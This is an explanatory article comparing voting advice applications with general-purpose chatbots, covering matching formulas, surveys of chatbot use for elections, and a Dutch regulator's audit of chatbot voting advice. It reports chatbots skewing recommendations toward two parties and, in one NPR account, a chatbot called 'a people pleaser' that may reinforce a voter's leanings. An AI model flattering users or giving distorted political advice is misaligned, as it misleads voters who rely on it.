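# Chatbots as voting advisers and their influence on users' political opinions

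## How does a voting advice tool work, and how does a chatbot differ from one?

Undecided voters can now type "who should I vote for?" into a chatbot, a general-purpose conversational program such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok or Le Chat. They may add a few lines about rents, taxes or immigration, and the reply may name a party. The companies that make chatbots did not build them to give voting advice. In much of Europe, voters already had a tool for that, the voting advice application. This website compares a user's answers to policy statements with the parties' positions and ranks the parties by agreement. Researchers often judge a chatbot's advice against such a tool's recommendations.

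A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The program splits the voter's message into small pieces, gives every possible next piece a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. Developers train the model further so that its replies read as helpful answers, partly by having people rate them. Many chatbots can also search the web and add the results to the text the model continues from. None of this requires a table of party positions or a scoring rule. A reply may compare the parties issue by issue, but the model produces that comparison in the same way as any other text.

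### From statements to a ranking

The Dutch StemWijzer, made by ProDemos, a partly state-funded organisation for civic education, is among the oldest voting tools. It began in 1989 as a booklet with 60 quotations from election programmes and a table for voters to add up their own scores, and a floppy disk followed in 1991 (ProDemos, *About the StemWijzer*). The first online edition, in 1998, had 6,500 users, and by 2023 there were over 9 million (Garzia, Marschall and colleagues, *Voting Advice Applications*, 2026). ProDemos' *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) reports more than 8 million completed questionnaires for the early 2025 election. Germans used their equivalent, the Wahl-O-Mat, around 26 million times before the 2025 federal election.

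These figures count uses, and one person can use a tool several times, so surveys give a better idea of reach. Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues report in *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?* that more than half of voters in the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden used such a tool before recent elections, as did about a fifth in Germany and Switzerland.

Work on a new edition starts with the statements. ProDemos' *Ga voor opkomst, ga voor StemWijzer!* (2025) describes the process for local elections. An editor reads all the election programmes, holds a workshop with the parties and drafts 60 to 70 statements. Each party answers agree, disagree or neutral to every draft and briefly explains its answer, and ProDemos checks the answers against the party's programme. The editors then keep 25 to 30 statements, mostly ones on which the parties clearly differ, because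 a statement that every party supports does not help voters choose. The national edition of October 2025 had 30 statements. One of them, according to ProDemos' *StemWijzer voor de Tweede Kamerverkiezing gelanceerd* (2025), was that the government should make it easier to build homes on farmland.

Other tools determine the parties' positions differently. The makers of Kieskompas, another Dutch tool, derive them from manifestos and other sources that anyone can check (van Veggel, Kamoen and Liebrecht, 2026, *Enhancing Voting Advice Applications*). The Swiss tool smartvote recommends individual candidates, who fill in the questionnaire themselves and must answer every question.

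The user then answers the same statements. In StemWijzer, the choices are agree, disagree, neither, or skip. According to ProDemos' *De StemWijzer, stap voor stap*, the user can then mark some statements as extra important, which makes them count double, and can drop parties from the comparison as long as three remain. The site adds up the agreements and lists the parties from best match to worst, each with a percentage.

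The Wahl-O-Mat uses a slightly finer scoring rule, which its publisher, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb), makes public in full. Under bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022), a party earns two points when its answer matches the user's, one point when only one of them is neutral, and none when they are opposed. Points are doubled for statements the user marks as important, and skipped statements are not counted. In the agency's worked example, with 38 statements and four parties, the best match gets 54 of 86 possible points, or 62.8%. A voter can therefore disagree with the top-ranked party on many statements.

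### The proximity model

Most of these tools rest on one idea about voting, that the right party is the one closest to the voter on the issues. Political scientists call this the proximity model, and Wagner and Ruusuvirta (2012), in *Matching voters to parties*, found that voting tools largely follow it. In the form used by Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, a study of one chatbot's advice to German voters, the score is:

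**Congruence with party j = − Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|**

Congruence means how closely a party's positions agree with the voter's. For each issue i, xᵢ is the voter's position, zᵢⱼ is party j's position, and wᵢ is how much the issue matters to the voter. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap between the two positions counts, not its direction. Σ adds up the weighted gaps over all the issues. A perfect match scores zero, and the minus sign means that every disagreement lowers the score.

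This example has one voter, three issues and three invented parties, with positions on a scale from 1 to 11 and weights from 1 to 5. On the first issue, a high position means more social services and higher taxes. On the second, it means tighter limits on immigration, and on the third, putting economic growth before climate protection.

| Issue | Voter's position | Weight | Party A | Party B | Party C |
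|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and services | 9 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Immigration | 8 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Climate and growth | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

Party A is 1 point away from the voter on taxes, 3 on immigration and 3 on climate, so its score is −(5×1 + 2×3 + 3×3) = −20. Party B scores −(5×4 + 2×0 + 3×1) = −23. Party C, which is far from the voter on nearly every issue, scores −57, so the tool recommends Party A.

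Now suppose immigration matters more to this voter than the first answer suggested, so its weight rises from 2 to 4. Party B agrees with the voter exactly on immigration, so its score stays at −23. Party A drops to −26 and Party C to −61. The tool now recommends Party B, although neither the voter nor any party has changed position.

The result also depends on how the tool measures distance. The formula above adds up the gaps, which mathematicians call city-block distance, and smartvote's *Methodenbeschreibung* (2026) prescribes it for the Swiss tool. An earlier version of the smartvote method used Euclidean distance, which squares each weighted gap, adds the squares and takes the root. Squaring makes one large disagreement count for more than several small ones. With the second set of weights, Party A is then 15.8 away from the voter and Party B 20.2, so Party A ranks first again because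 B's big gap on taxes now counts heavily.

Louwerse and Rosema (2014), in *The design effects of voting advice applications*, also ran the answers of real StemWijzer users through other matching methods and found that the advice depended strongly on the method. StemWijzer and Germany's Wahl-O-Mat use different scores when a voter agrees with a statement and a party is neutral. The Wahl-O-Mat gives the party half the points. StemWijzer gives it none, according to CDA's *Handreiking deelname stemwijzers* (2021), a guide in which the Dutch Christian Democrats told their local branches how to rank first in the tool's results. wahlkabine.at, an Austrian tool, also weights each issue by its importance to the party, which most formulas leave out.

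The CDA guide shows how a party can answer a voting advice tool strategically. It advises branches to choose "agree" or "disagree" almost always, even when the party's real view is more nuanced, because users picked "neither" least often on all 30 statements of the 2021 national edition. Where the party holds an unpopular view, the guide advises branches to see whether they can justify giving the same answer as the other parties, because the editors normally drop statements on which the parties agree. It also warns that wording affects how people respond, for example when a statement says that even very rich parents, rather than all parents, receive child benefit and should keep it. Germann and colleagues conclude from earlier research that the quality of the advice depends on which statements the makers choose, how they phrase them, how they code the parties and how they calculate the match.

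A proximity score also leaves out whether a party leader is competent, whether the party can win, and whether the voter trusts it to keep its promises. Some political theorists discussed by van Veggel and colleagues object that matching treats a voter's opinions as settled, when an election campaign ought to give people reasons to reconsider them. A voting tool is therefore a good benchmark, because people can inspect its assumptions, but it does not show which party a person ought to support. If a study finds that a chatbot recommends a party "too often", that means more often than a particular matching rule does on a particular set of issues.

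### What voting tools do to voters

Voting advice tools have been around for decades, so there is a fair amount of research on whether they affect people. The results also show how easily such effects can be overstated.

*Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications* (Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz, 2021) pooled 55 estimates from 22 studies with 73,673 participants in nine countries. The odds of voting were 1.87 times as high for users as for non-users, so if 80% of non-users vote, about 88% of users do. Users' odds of changing their vote were 1.44 times as high. Users knew only slightly more about where the parties stand. The correlation between use and knowledge was 0.09, with a margin of error that just included zero.

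Most of those studies compared people who had chosen to use a tool with people who had not, and people who seek out a voting tool are probably already more interested in the election. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning or encouraging use at random. In the experiments alone, the odds ratio fell to 1.24 for turnout and 1.04 for vote choice, and neither was statistically distinguishable from no effect.

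The experiments do not settle the matter, because they had weaknesses too. Most only encouraged people to use a tool, and in countries where the tools are popular, many people in the comparison group used one anyway. In one Swiss experiment, 83% of the encouraged group used one, as did 69% of the comparison group. The researchers also usually did not know what advice each person had received. They counted how many people switched parties, although advice that confirms a voter's choice should make switching less likely.

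Germann and colleagues designed a study around these problems at the 2024 British general election. Of 3,350 participants in an online panel, about half had to complete a voting tool with 25 policy questions before they could finish the survey. The rest answered the same questions but saw no result, so the researchers knew which party the tool would have ranked first for them. Immediately afterwards, tool users were 3.7 percentage points more likely than the others to say they would vote for their top-ranked party. Three days later the difference was 3 points, and in the vote itself it was 1.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance. But among voters who had been undecided beforehand, tool users were 6.7 percentage points more likely to have voted for their top-ranked party. Using the tool did not change turnout.

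Users also knew better which parties were close to them, and part of that gain remained after the election. A parallel experiment with about 29,000 people who had come to the public version of the tool on their own also found a shift in party preferences, roughly half as large. Other recent work is mixed. Garzia and colleagues cite one set of large field experiments that found an effect on party choice but none on turnout, and another study that found only a gain in knowledge. Together, these studies suggest that voting tools teach people something about the parties and can tip some undecided voters, and that the large effects on turnout in the early literature mostly reflect who uses the tools.

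### Where a chatbot differs

A person could recalculate a StemWijzer result by hand, and ProDemos stresses that the outcome is not a "black box". A chatbot, by contrast, has no published matching rule. It may give reasons for its recommendation, and Atkinson and Saproza observe that the models tend to reason from a voter's preferences and priorities, somewhat as a voting tool does. But those reasons are also generated text, and nobody outside the company (and perhaps nobody inside it) can trace how the training data, the human ratings and the developer's instructions combined to favour one party over another.

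A chatbot draws on training text of different ages and origins for its information about a party, rather than on positions the party has approved for the current election. Because that text stops at a cut-off date, the chatbot will miss promises made late in a campaign unless it searches the web, in which case its answers depend heavily on which pages it finds.

A voting tool also asks everyone to respond to the same statements, whereas chatbot users describe their views in their own words and can raise subjects that no editor put on the list. Van Veggel and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 60 voters thought aloud while filling in a voting tool. Many stumbled over terms or did not know what the current policy was. Such voters rarely look anything up and tend to click on the middle answer or "no opinion", which makes the advice less reliable. A chatbot can explain what a tax is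 before asking whether it should rise, and researchers have begun attaching chatbots to voting tools for this reason. However, the model has to turn loose remarks into positions and priorities, and the voter cannot check how it did so. It could give "I worry about immigration" a weight of 2 or of 4, and in the example above that difference decides which party wins.

StemWijzer gives the same ranking every time a voter enters the same set of answers. A chatbot may name a different party when a voter asks the same question again in the same words, because a language model usually picks its words partly by chance. A voter who asks only once cannot tell whether the answer would change. A single reply is therefore weak evidence for researchers, who have to ask the same question many times.

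Chatbots may also reach people whom voting tools miss. The heaviest users of voting tools are young, highly educated and interested in politics, the people who need help least. Atkinson and Saproza argue that chatbots could do better because they are built into apps that people already use for other reasons, and because a conversation is easier than a long questionnaire. If they are right, chatbots' advice, good or bad, would reach voters who know less about the parties and are less able to spot mistakes.

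What chatbots recommend and whether talking to them changes people's minds are separate questions that need different methods. To find out what a chatbot recommends, researchers use an audit, a systematic test in which they give it many voter profiles (sets of policy answers that stand in for real voters) and record which parties it suggests. The Dutch data protection authority did this before the October 2025 election. An audit can show that a chatbot leans towards a party, but it cannot show that anyone would follow the advice, because no voters take part. To find out whether talking to a chatbot changes minds, researchers need an experiment in which they randomly assign people to different versions of the chatbot and compare the groups' opinions or votes afterwards. The British study of voting tools is a reason to study both questions, because its researchers found no effect when they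 counted only how many people had switched parties, but did find one when they took into account which party the tool had recommended to each person.

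## How many voters ask chatbots about elections, and who are they?

In recent surveys, the share of people who ask chatbots about politics or elections ranges from 8% to more than 40%. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the surveys asked. Many people use chatbots, fewer ask them about politics, and fewer still ask for help choosing a party or candidate. Some of those who ask ignore the answer. Headlines often give a figure for one of these groups as if it described another.

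A Dutch survey from before the parliamentary election of October 2025 is a good example. AlgoSoc, a research consortium that includes the University of Amsterdam, asked 1,220 members of a standing survey panel how likely they were to ask ChatGPT or another AI chatbot for advice on political candidates, parties or election issues. According to AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025), 10% said they were likely to, 13% said they might and 77% said it was unlikely. Younger people were much more open to the idea:

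| Age | Likely to ask | Might ask | Not likely to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 34 | 17.2% | 18.6% | 64.2% |
| 35 to 54 | 8.4% | 15.9% | 75.7% |
| 55 and older | 5.9% | 9.9% | 84.2% |

These answers describe intentions, so the number of people who actually ask a chatbot could be higher or lower. The question also covers more than voting advice, because it counts people who want a chatbot to explain a housing policy together with people who want to be told which party to vote for.

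De León, Votta and colleagues (2025) estimate that roughly 1.8 million people could be asking a chatbot for advice. That is a tenth of the Dutch population, including children. A tenth of the roughly 13.5 million eligible voters would be about 1.4 million. The researchers add that the true number could be higher, since people underreport behaviour they think others disapprove of. It could also be lower, if many people who intend to ask a chatbot never do.

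### Using chatbots and asking them about politics

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of 5,119 US adults surveyed in February 2026 said they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, when the question was slightly different. About a quarter used them daily. Of all adults surveyed, 42% used chatbots to search for information, but only 13% used them to get news. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) mistakenly gives the 42% as a share of chatbot users. The share among users would be about 86%.

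In August 2026, 15% of American adults said they got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, according to *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026). Another 65% said they never did, and only 1% named chatbots as their preferred source.

Even fewer people use chatbots for election information. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October 2026, about three weeks before the midterm elections, and 8% said they were using chatbots for information about those elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). That is about 15% of chatbot users. The survey ended too early to count people who first asked a chatbot in the final days before the vote.

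The most cited British figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Its researchers surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after the July 2024 general election. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had sought political information from a chatbot. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as information "directly relevant to their electoral choice".

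The survey asked whether people had sought "information or advice" from a chatbot in the past four weeks on a list of topics. One topic was British current affairs or political issues, including the election, so the count could include people who had asked about a rail strike but not about the election. When the same survey asked which sources people had used to find out about politics or current affairs, only 9% picked chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 36% for social media.

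Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen (2026), in *How AI is shaping elections*, asked 2,137 British adults the question about sources in 2026, and 20.3% picked chatbots. They suggest that this kind of use may have more than doubled in two years. Growth is very plausible, but its size is uncertain because the two samples differ. In the 2026 sample, 93% had used a chatbot and 36% used one daily, so it probably overrepresented people who are comfortable with the technology.

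An American poll shows how much a question's wording can affect the answers. In March 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 adults to pick their reasons for using chatbots to inform themselves about politics. *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports that 56% chose "never", so 44% gave at least one reason. The most common were checking something they had seen or heard (24%) and learning about a current issue (23%). The 44% is more than five times Pew's 8%, partly because politics is much broader than one set of elections. The question was also worded as if respondents used chatbots this way, with "never" as one answer on a list of reasons, which may have led people who had done so only once or twice to pick a reason.

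All these figures leave out people who read AI-written text about politics without opening a chatbot. Search engines now often place an AI summary above their results, and 60% of American adults told Pew Research Center that they read such summaries. In the survey by Yousefi and colleagues, slightly more people got political information from Google's summaries (24.6%) than from chatbots.

### Asking for help with the vote

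Far fewer people ask a chatbot to help them choose a candidate. Of the 8% of U.S. adults who used chatbots for election information in Pew's October survey, 40% had sought suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, according to the news site FingerLakes1.com in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). That is about 3% of all adults. The estimate is rough because only 427 respondents had used chatbots for election information, and the margin of error for that group was 5.7 percentage points. The wording could also cover people who asked how to compare candidates but didn't want a recommendation.

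*From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Strathclyde survey from the week before the Scottish Parliament election of May 2026. In it, 71% of respondents said they had never used chatbots for anything to do with the election. About one in ten had used them to research party policies, learn about candidates or check claims, and 7% had used one to help decide whom to vote for.

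The table sets these results beside the surveys that asked about intentions or attitudes.

| What people said | Share | Who and when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sought suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for | about 3% | US adults, October 2026 | Van Green |
| Had used AI to help decide their vote | 4.5% | UK adults, 2026 | Yousefi and colleagues |
| Had used a chatbot to help decide their vote | 7% | Scottish respondents, May 2026 | Luxton and colleagues |
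| Likely to ask for advice on candidates, parties or issues | 10% | Dutch citizens, October 2025 | AlgoSoc |
| Open to using AI to help decide their vote | 14.1% | UK adults, 2026 | Yousefi and colleagues |
| Comfortable using a chatbot to help decide their vote | 37% | US adults, March 2026 | Verasight |

Only the top three rows describe something people had done. In the one survey that asked the same people about both past use and willingness, three times as many were open to asking for help with their vote as had asked. Two other American polls also suggest that more people expect to use chatbots for election information than do so. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that 15% of 1,892 registered voters polled by the firm Change Research in May 2026 said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. In October, Van Green found 8% of adults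 using one for election information. The two polls covered different populations and asked different questions, so the gap does not measure how many people failed to do what they intended, but it is still a reason not to read the Dutch 10% as a count of users.

None of these surveys shows how many people followed the advice. To find out, researchers would need to know what the chatbot recommended, how the person voted, and how they would have voted without it. The closest evidence is people's own reports of being influenced. In the survey by Yousefi and colleagues, 10.1% of respondents who had asked AI about a politician said the answer made them less favourable to that politician, and 9.6% said it made them more favourable. In the survey by Luettgau and colleagues, 40% of those who had used chatbots for political information said it had affected how likely they were to vote at all, and 79%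 of that group said they had become more likely to. People are poor judges of what changed their minds, so these answers are weak evidence of influence in either direction.

### What voters ask

Most people who consult a chatbot about an election want facts. In Pew's October survey, 76% of them had looked for candidates' positions, 71% had checked something they had heard or read, and 65% had asked about candidates' lives and careers. 40% had asked for practical details such as where to vote, and the same share had asked for suggestions on how to choose.

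Some of the demand comes from the length of American ballots. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a New York Times story about Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles County voter who faced dozens of local contests. Taylor gave Claude a photo of the ballot and asked, "So, who do I vote for here?" Claude at first declined to answer. Several voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for minor races that get little news coverage. Others used chatbots to make tables comparing candidates for governor or to check viral claims.

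NPR also followed Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through the midterm ballot with ChatGPT one September evening. The chatbot had refused when he raised politics earlier. This time it replied that it should not tell him how to vote but could compare the candidates by criteria he chose. Johnson explained that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to Donald Trump's Make America Great Again movement. He leans left on immigration, and he then asked about that issue in the Senate race. ChatGPT summarised the record of the Republican senator, Shelley Moore Capito. It added that her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, had published less on the subject, and that it had not assumed she held the usual Democratic positions.

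Johnson could reasonably have described that conversation to a pollster as looking up candidates' positions, seeking help in choosing, or both. He asked for facts about candidates to find the one who best matched his values, and the chatbot sorted those facts by the priorities he had given it. He called ChatGPT "a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that such a chatbot may select points that reinforce the way a voter already leans, leaving the voter more confident without having learned much.

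People use chatbots for political information mainly because they are convenient. Among Scots who had used AI for this purpose, 44% told Luxton and colleagues that it was faster than other sources and 36% that it was easier. De León and colleagues expect that people will often turn to chatbots only days before an election, as earlier research found they do with StemWijzer or Kieskompas, but there is no data yet on when chatbot users ask.

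### Who the users are

In most surveys the users are young. Van Green's overall figure of 8% was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among those aged 50 and over. In Scotland, 13% of 16- to 24-year-olds and 10% of 25- to 34-year-olds had used a chatbot to help decide their vote, while nearly 90% of people over 65 never used one for the election. In the Change Research poll, 21% of voters under 35 planned to learn about candidates from a chatbot, compared with 8% of those over 65.

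Yousefi and colleagues, however, found no significant difference between age groups. This may be because nearly everyone in their sample had used a chatbot. In the general population, young people are more likely to use one for any purpose: 57% of American adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Much of the age gap in election use may therefore reflect this difference in overall use, in which case it should shrink as more older people start using chatbots.

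Other differences are smaller or less consistent. Men were slightly more likely than women to use chatbots for politics in the British survey (22.6% against 18.3%) and slightly more likely to say they planned to do so in the Change Research poll (17% against 13%). In the same American poll, 21% of voters of colour planned to use a chatbot, compared with 12% of white voters. Supporters of most British parties used chatbots for political information at similar rates, between 21% and 24%, but only 14% of Green supporters did.

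People who use chatbots do not always trust them. In Scotland, only 13% of respondents thought AI-generated political information was very or completely accurate. The age groups that used chatbots most were also the most likely to call them biased. Among 16- to 24-year-olds, 48% did so, compared with 40% of all respondents.

Chatbot users are mostly young, like the users of traditional voting tools. There is very little evidence on whether chatbots also reach the less educated and less politically interested voters whom those tools miss, as Atkinson and Saproza hope. One result from the Change Research poll counts against that hope. Among voters undecided between the parties in the congressional elections, only 9% planned to learn about candidates from a chatbot, compared with 15% of Democratic and 17% of Republican voters. The undecided voters were also less likely to plan on using any of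 the other sources in the poll, from news articles to friends.

*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) provides limited evidence on who benefits. Participants tried a prototype chatbot built on a voting advice application, and most felt they had learned something about the political landscape. People with fairly high political interest had about twice the odds of reporting a larger gain as those with the highest interest. People with fairly low confidence in their own grasp of politics had about 2.5 times the odds of the most confident. Those who already liked AI or often used chatbots also reported learning more. These gains are self-reported, and because the researchers recruited the participants, the study cannot show which voters would use such a chatbot on their own.

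## What did the Dutch data protection authority find?

On 21 October 2025, eight days before the Dutch parliamentary election, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, warned voters not to rely on chatbots for voting advice. The authority enforces privacy law and coordinates the supervision of algorithms and AI in the Netherlands. Its staff had given four chatbots a large set of voter profiles and asked which parties suited them best. The chatbots put one of the same two parties first in just over 56% of cases. Judging that figure requires knowing how often those two parties should have come first.

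### How the test worked

The authority published the test as a special issue of its regular report on AI, titled *AI-chatbots als stemhulp* ("AI chatbots as voting aids"). *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) summarises the test and explains why the authority ran it. Dutch media had reported that people were asking chatbots for voting advice and getting slanted, random or wrong answers. Chatbots were also becoming a source of news, used by 11% of Dutch people aged 18 to 34 and 5% of the whole population.

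The four chatbots were OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Mistral's Le Chat. The authority used statements from the voting tools StemWijzer and Kieskompas to build profiles of people whose views fit a particular party, such as the Christian Democrats (CDA). It then asked each chatbot which three parties best suited each profile, and checked whether the advice matched the party the profile was built to fit.

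With this design, every question has a known right answer. If a profile repeats a party's own answers exactly, no other party can be closer under any matching formula.

Press accounts differ on the number of profiles. In the Euronews article *Fact check*, Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report 200 for each of the 15 parties in parliament, or 3,000 in total. Other accounts give a total of 1,500. Both could be right if the authority made 100 profiles per party from each of the two voting tools, but that is a guess.

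The discrepancy hardly affects the headline result. The margin of error for a share of 56% would be about 2.5 percentage points with only 1,500 answers, and about 1 point with 3,000 profiles and four chatbots. The real margin is probably somewhat wider, because profiles for the same party resemble one another, but chance cannot explain a gap of 20 or 40 points. A bigger limitation is that the numbers describe the chatbots of autumn 2025, and companies replace their models often.

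### Which parties came first

The two favoured parties were the PVV, the far-right Party for Freedom led by Geert Wilders, and GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of the Green Left and Labour parties then led by Frans Timmermans. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts their shares at about 30% and 25%. The authority's press release, *AP warns* (2025), reports that one unnamed chatbot put one of the two first in more than 80% of cases. If all four chatbots handled the same number of profiles, the other three did so in no more than about half of cases on average.

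| Party | Description | How often chatbots put it first |
|---|---|---|
| PVV | Far right, anti-immigration | About 30% |
| GroenLinks-PvdA | Green and social democratic | About 25% |
| JA21 | Right-wing, founded in 2020 | Surprisingly often |
| D66, VVD, SP, PvdD | Progressive liberals, conservative liberals, Socialists, Party for the Animals | Much less often |
| CDA, BBB, SGP, DENK | Christian Democrats, Farmer-Citizen Movement, orthodox Protestants, a party that campaigns against discrimination | Almost never |

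The last row shows the most serious result. According to the authority, the chatbots almost never ranked these four of the 15 parties first, even when the profile matched one of them exactly. A voter who agreed with the CDA on every statement would almost never have seen it at the top of the list.

Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien note that the chatbots recommended JA21 surprisingly often, although the party is young and gets comparatively little media coverage. The skew therefore did not arise simply because chatbots name the best-known parties.

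The authority also overstates its finding in the press release, where it says that the chatbots arrived at the same two parties "regardless of the user's question or command". Its own later summary shows that a voter's opinions did make a difference, since the chatbots mostly sent left-wing profiles to one party and right-wing profiles to the other. They were poor at distinguishing between parties on the same side.

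### The vacuum cleaner effect

The authority calls this pattern a *stofzuigereffect*, or vacuum cleaner effect: on each side of politics, the chatbots assign profiles that belong to neighbouring parties to a single party. They assigned most left-wing progressive profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and most right-wing conservative ones to the PVV. Joost van der Burgt, the authority's project manager, told Euronews that the chatbots had oversimplified Dutch politics on both the left and the right.

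For example, suppose a voter gives the same answers as the SGP to all 30 statements in StemWijzer, and the PVV agrees with 20 of those answers. StemWijzer would list the SGP first with 100% and the PVV further down with 67%. A chatbot that recognises only "conservative, right-wing" from the same answers might name the PVV. It would have the voter's general direction right and could cite 20 real points of agreement, but it would have missed the ten statements on which the two parties differ, which should decide between them.

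Voters would find this kind of mistake hard to notice. Someone who favours higher wealth taxes and strict climate policy would be surprised if the PVV topped the list, but not if GroenLinks-PvdA did, even if the Party for the Animals was the better match. Voters would need to know the smaller party's positions to spot the error, and those who do have less reason to ask a chatbot for advice.

The authority found that chatbots almost never recommended parties in the political centre, where larger parties on both sides can also draw away the voter profiles that match them. The authority concluded that the chatbots presented the Dutch party system as simpler and more polarised than it is. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) quotes the description "highly distorted and polarised view" of politics.

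The authority also measured the average distance between the advice and the profiles on a map of the political landscape. This distance is a better indication of the harm to a voter than a count of how often the matching party came first. Under such a count, sending a Party for the Animals voter to GroenLinks-PvdA is one error, and so is sending a CDA voter to the PVV, but the second voter probably ends up with a party much further from their own views.

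Van der Burgt suggested that a well-known party on the right side of the spectrum looks like a "safe choice" to a language model. The test measured only the recommendations, so it cannot confirm that explanation.

### Is 56% a lot?

The recommendation skew is the gap between how often a chatbot recommends a party and how often it should, so its size depends on the benchmark. Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) reports the 56% alongside the number of parties then in parliament, which was 15. Those parties are the right starting point because the authority built its profiles around them.

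If every party had the same number of profiles, a chatbot that matched every profile correctly would put each party first in one case out of 15, and the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA together in 2/15 of cases, or 13%. The chatbots put these two parties first about four times as often, a difference of 43 percentage points.

This benchmark also gives a minimum for the number of mistakes. The 56% is made up of profiles for the two favoured parties and profiles for the other 13:

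**56% = (2/15) × a + (13/15) × b**

Here, a is the share of the PVV's and GroenLinks-PvdA's own profiles for which a chatbot put either of the two parties first, and b is the same share among the profiles for the other 13 parties. Every case counted in b is an error. b is lowest if a is 100%, meaning that the chatbots always put one of the two parties first for those parties' own profiles. In that case b is 49%, so the chatbots put the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first for at least about half of the profiles built for other parties. For the chatbot with the strongest skew, the minimum is more than three-quarters.

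The calculation assumes the same number of profiles for each party and a clear right answer for each profile. The second assumption may not hold perfectly. A party has only one set of official answers, so its 200 profiles must differ in some way, perhaps in a few opinions or in the statements they include. Some profiles could therefore be closer to a neighbouring party than to the one they were built for. But such cases should occur in both directions, and they are very unlikely to add 43 points to the same two parties. They also cannot explain the failures on exact matches.

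The 56% can also be compared with the two parties' popularity. Polls before the election gave them about 36% together, and they were forecast to be the two largest parties, which makes the 56% look less extreme.

| Benchmark or result | PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA together |
|---|---|
| Perfect matching, equal numbers of profiles for 15 parties | 13% |
| Seats won in the election of 29 October 2025 | 31% |
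| Support in polls before the election | About 36% |
| First recommendations, all four chatbots | Just over 56% |
| First recommendations, most skewed chatbot | More than 80% |

The polls show that the chatbots favoured the two parties even more than they would have by ignoring the profiles and picking parties at random in proportion to their support. But the polls do not show what good advice would have looked like in this test, because the authority did not draw its profiles from the electorate and gave a small party such as the SGP as many profiles as the PVV.

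With real voters, the two parties should come first more often, since more people support them, but the chatbots would also have put them first more often. Suppose that 36% of users hold the views of one of the two parties and get the right advice, and that chatbots send 49% of everyone else to one of them, as in the calculation above. The two parties would then come first for about 67% of users (36% plus 49% of the remaining 64%), about 31 points more than the 36% who hold their views. This is only an illustration, because it assumes that chatbots misjudge voters of each of the other 13 parties equally often, but it shows why subtracting 36 from 56 probably understates the skew.

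Not all of the overlooked parties were marginal. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien describe the CDA as one of the "smaller fringe parties", but it won 18 of the 150 seats in the election, two fewer than GroenLinks-PvdA.

### From profiles to real conversations

The audit gave chatbots neatly organised profiles of opinions based on a voting tool. Real users rarely supply anything so complete. If a chatbot, even with a full profile, cannot distinguish between parties with similar positions, it may do worse when someone types only two sentences about rents and immigration.

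Real users also mention things that a list of policy answers leaves out. A chatbot may be more likely to suggest the BBB to a voter who says they run a dairy farm, or the SGP to one who says their faith guides their vote, than if it had only their answers on taxes and housing. Users can also ask why a party is missing or rule out a leader they distrust. A conversation could therefore correct the skew or make it worse, and a test built on profiles cannot show which.

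The authority asked for three parties, so its figures do not measure how well chatbots compare candidates or explain a policy, which many people ask them to do.

Even when people ask for a recommendation, the first party listed is only part of the answer. A list of three gives the voter two more parties to look into, and a CDA voter is better served by a list that puts the CDA second than by one that omits it. For comparison, a chatbot that picked three of the 15 parties at random would include the right one 20% of the time.

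Finally, the profiles represent parties more than their voters. Few CDA voters agree with the CDA on everything. Many voters hold a mixture of views that fits no party particularly well, which makes it harder to judge whether a recommendation is right for them. Profiles that closely match one party are an easier test, so the chatbots' failure on them is more worrying.

### What the authority concluded

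The authority judged chatbots unsuitable as voting aids and gave two main reasons. The first is that the distortion in their advice could lead people to vote for a party that does not suit them and, across many voters, affect the election as a whole. Monique Verdier, the authority's vice-chair, said that chatbots "routinely miss the mark" as voting aids and that voters may not realise it.

The second objection is that nobody outside the companies can work out why a chatbot gives a particular recommendation, whereas voters, researchers and journalists can all check a traditional voting tool. It would remain even if chatbots became much more accurate. Outsiders can still monitor what chatbots recommend, as the authority did when it measured their political lean without seeing inside them, but they cannot help an individual voter check a single answer.

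The press release is less convincing when it says that StemWijzer and Kieskompas "do not give voting advice" and only show which parties fit the user's preferences. StemWijzer ranks the parties by percentage, and a voter can easily read the top result as advice.

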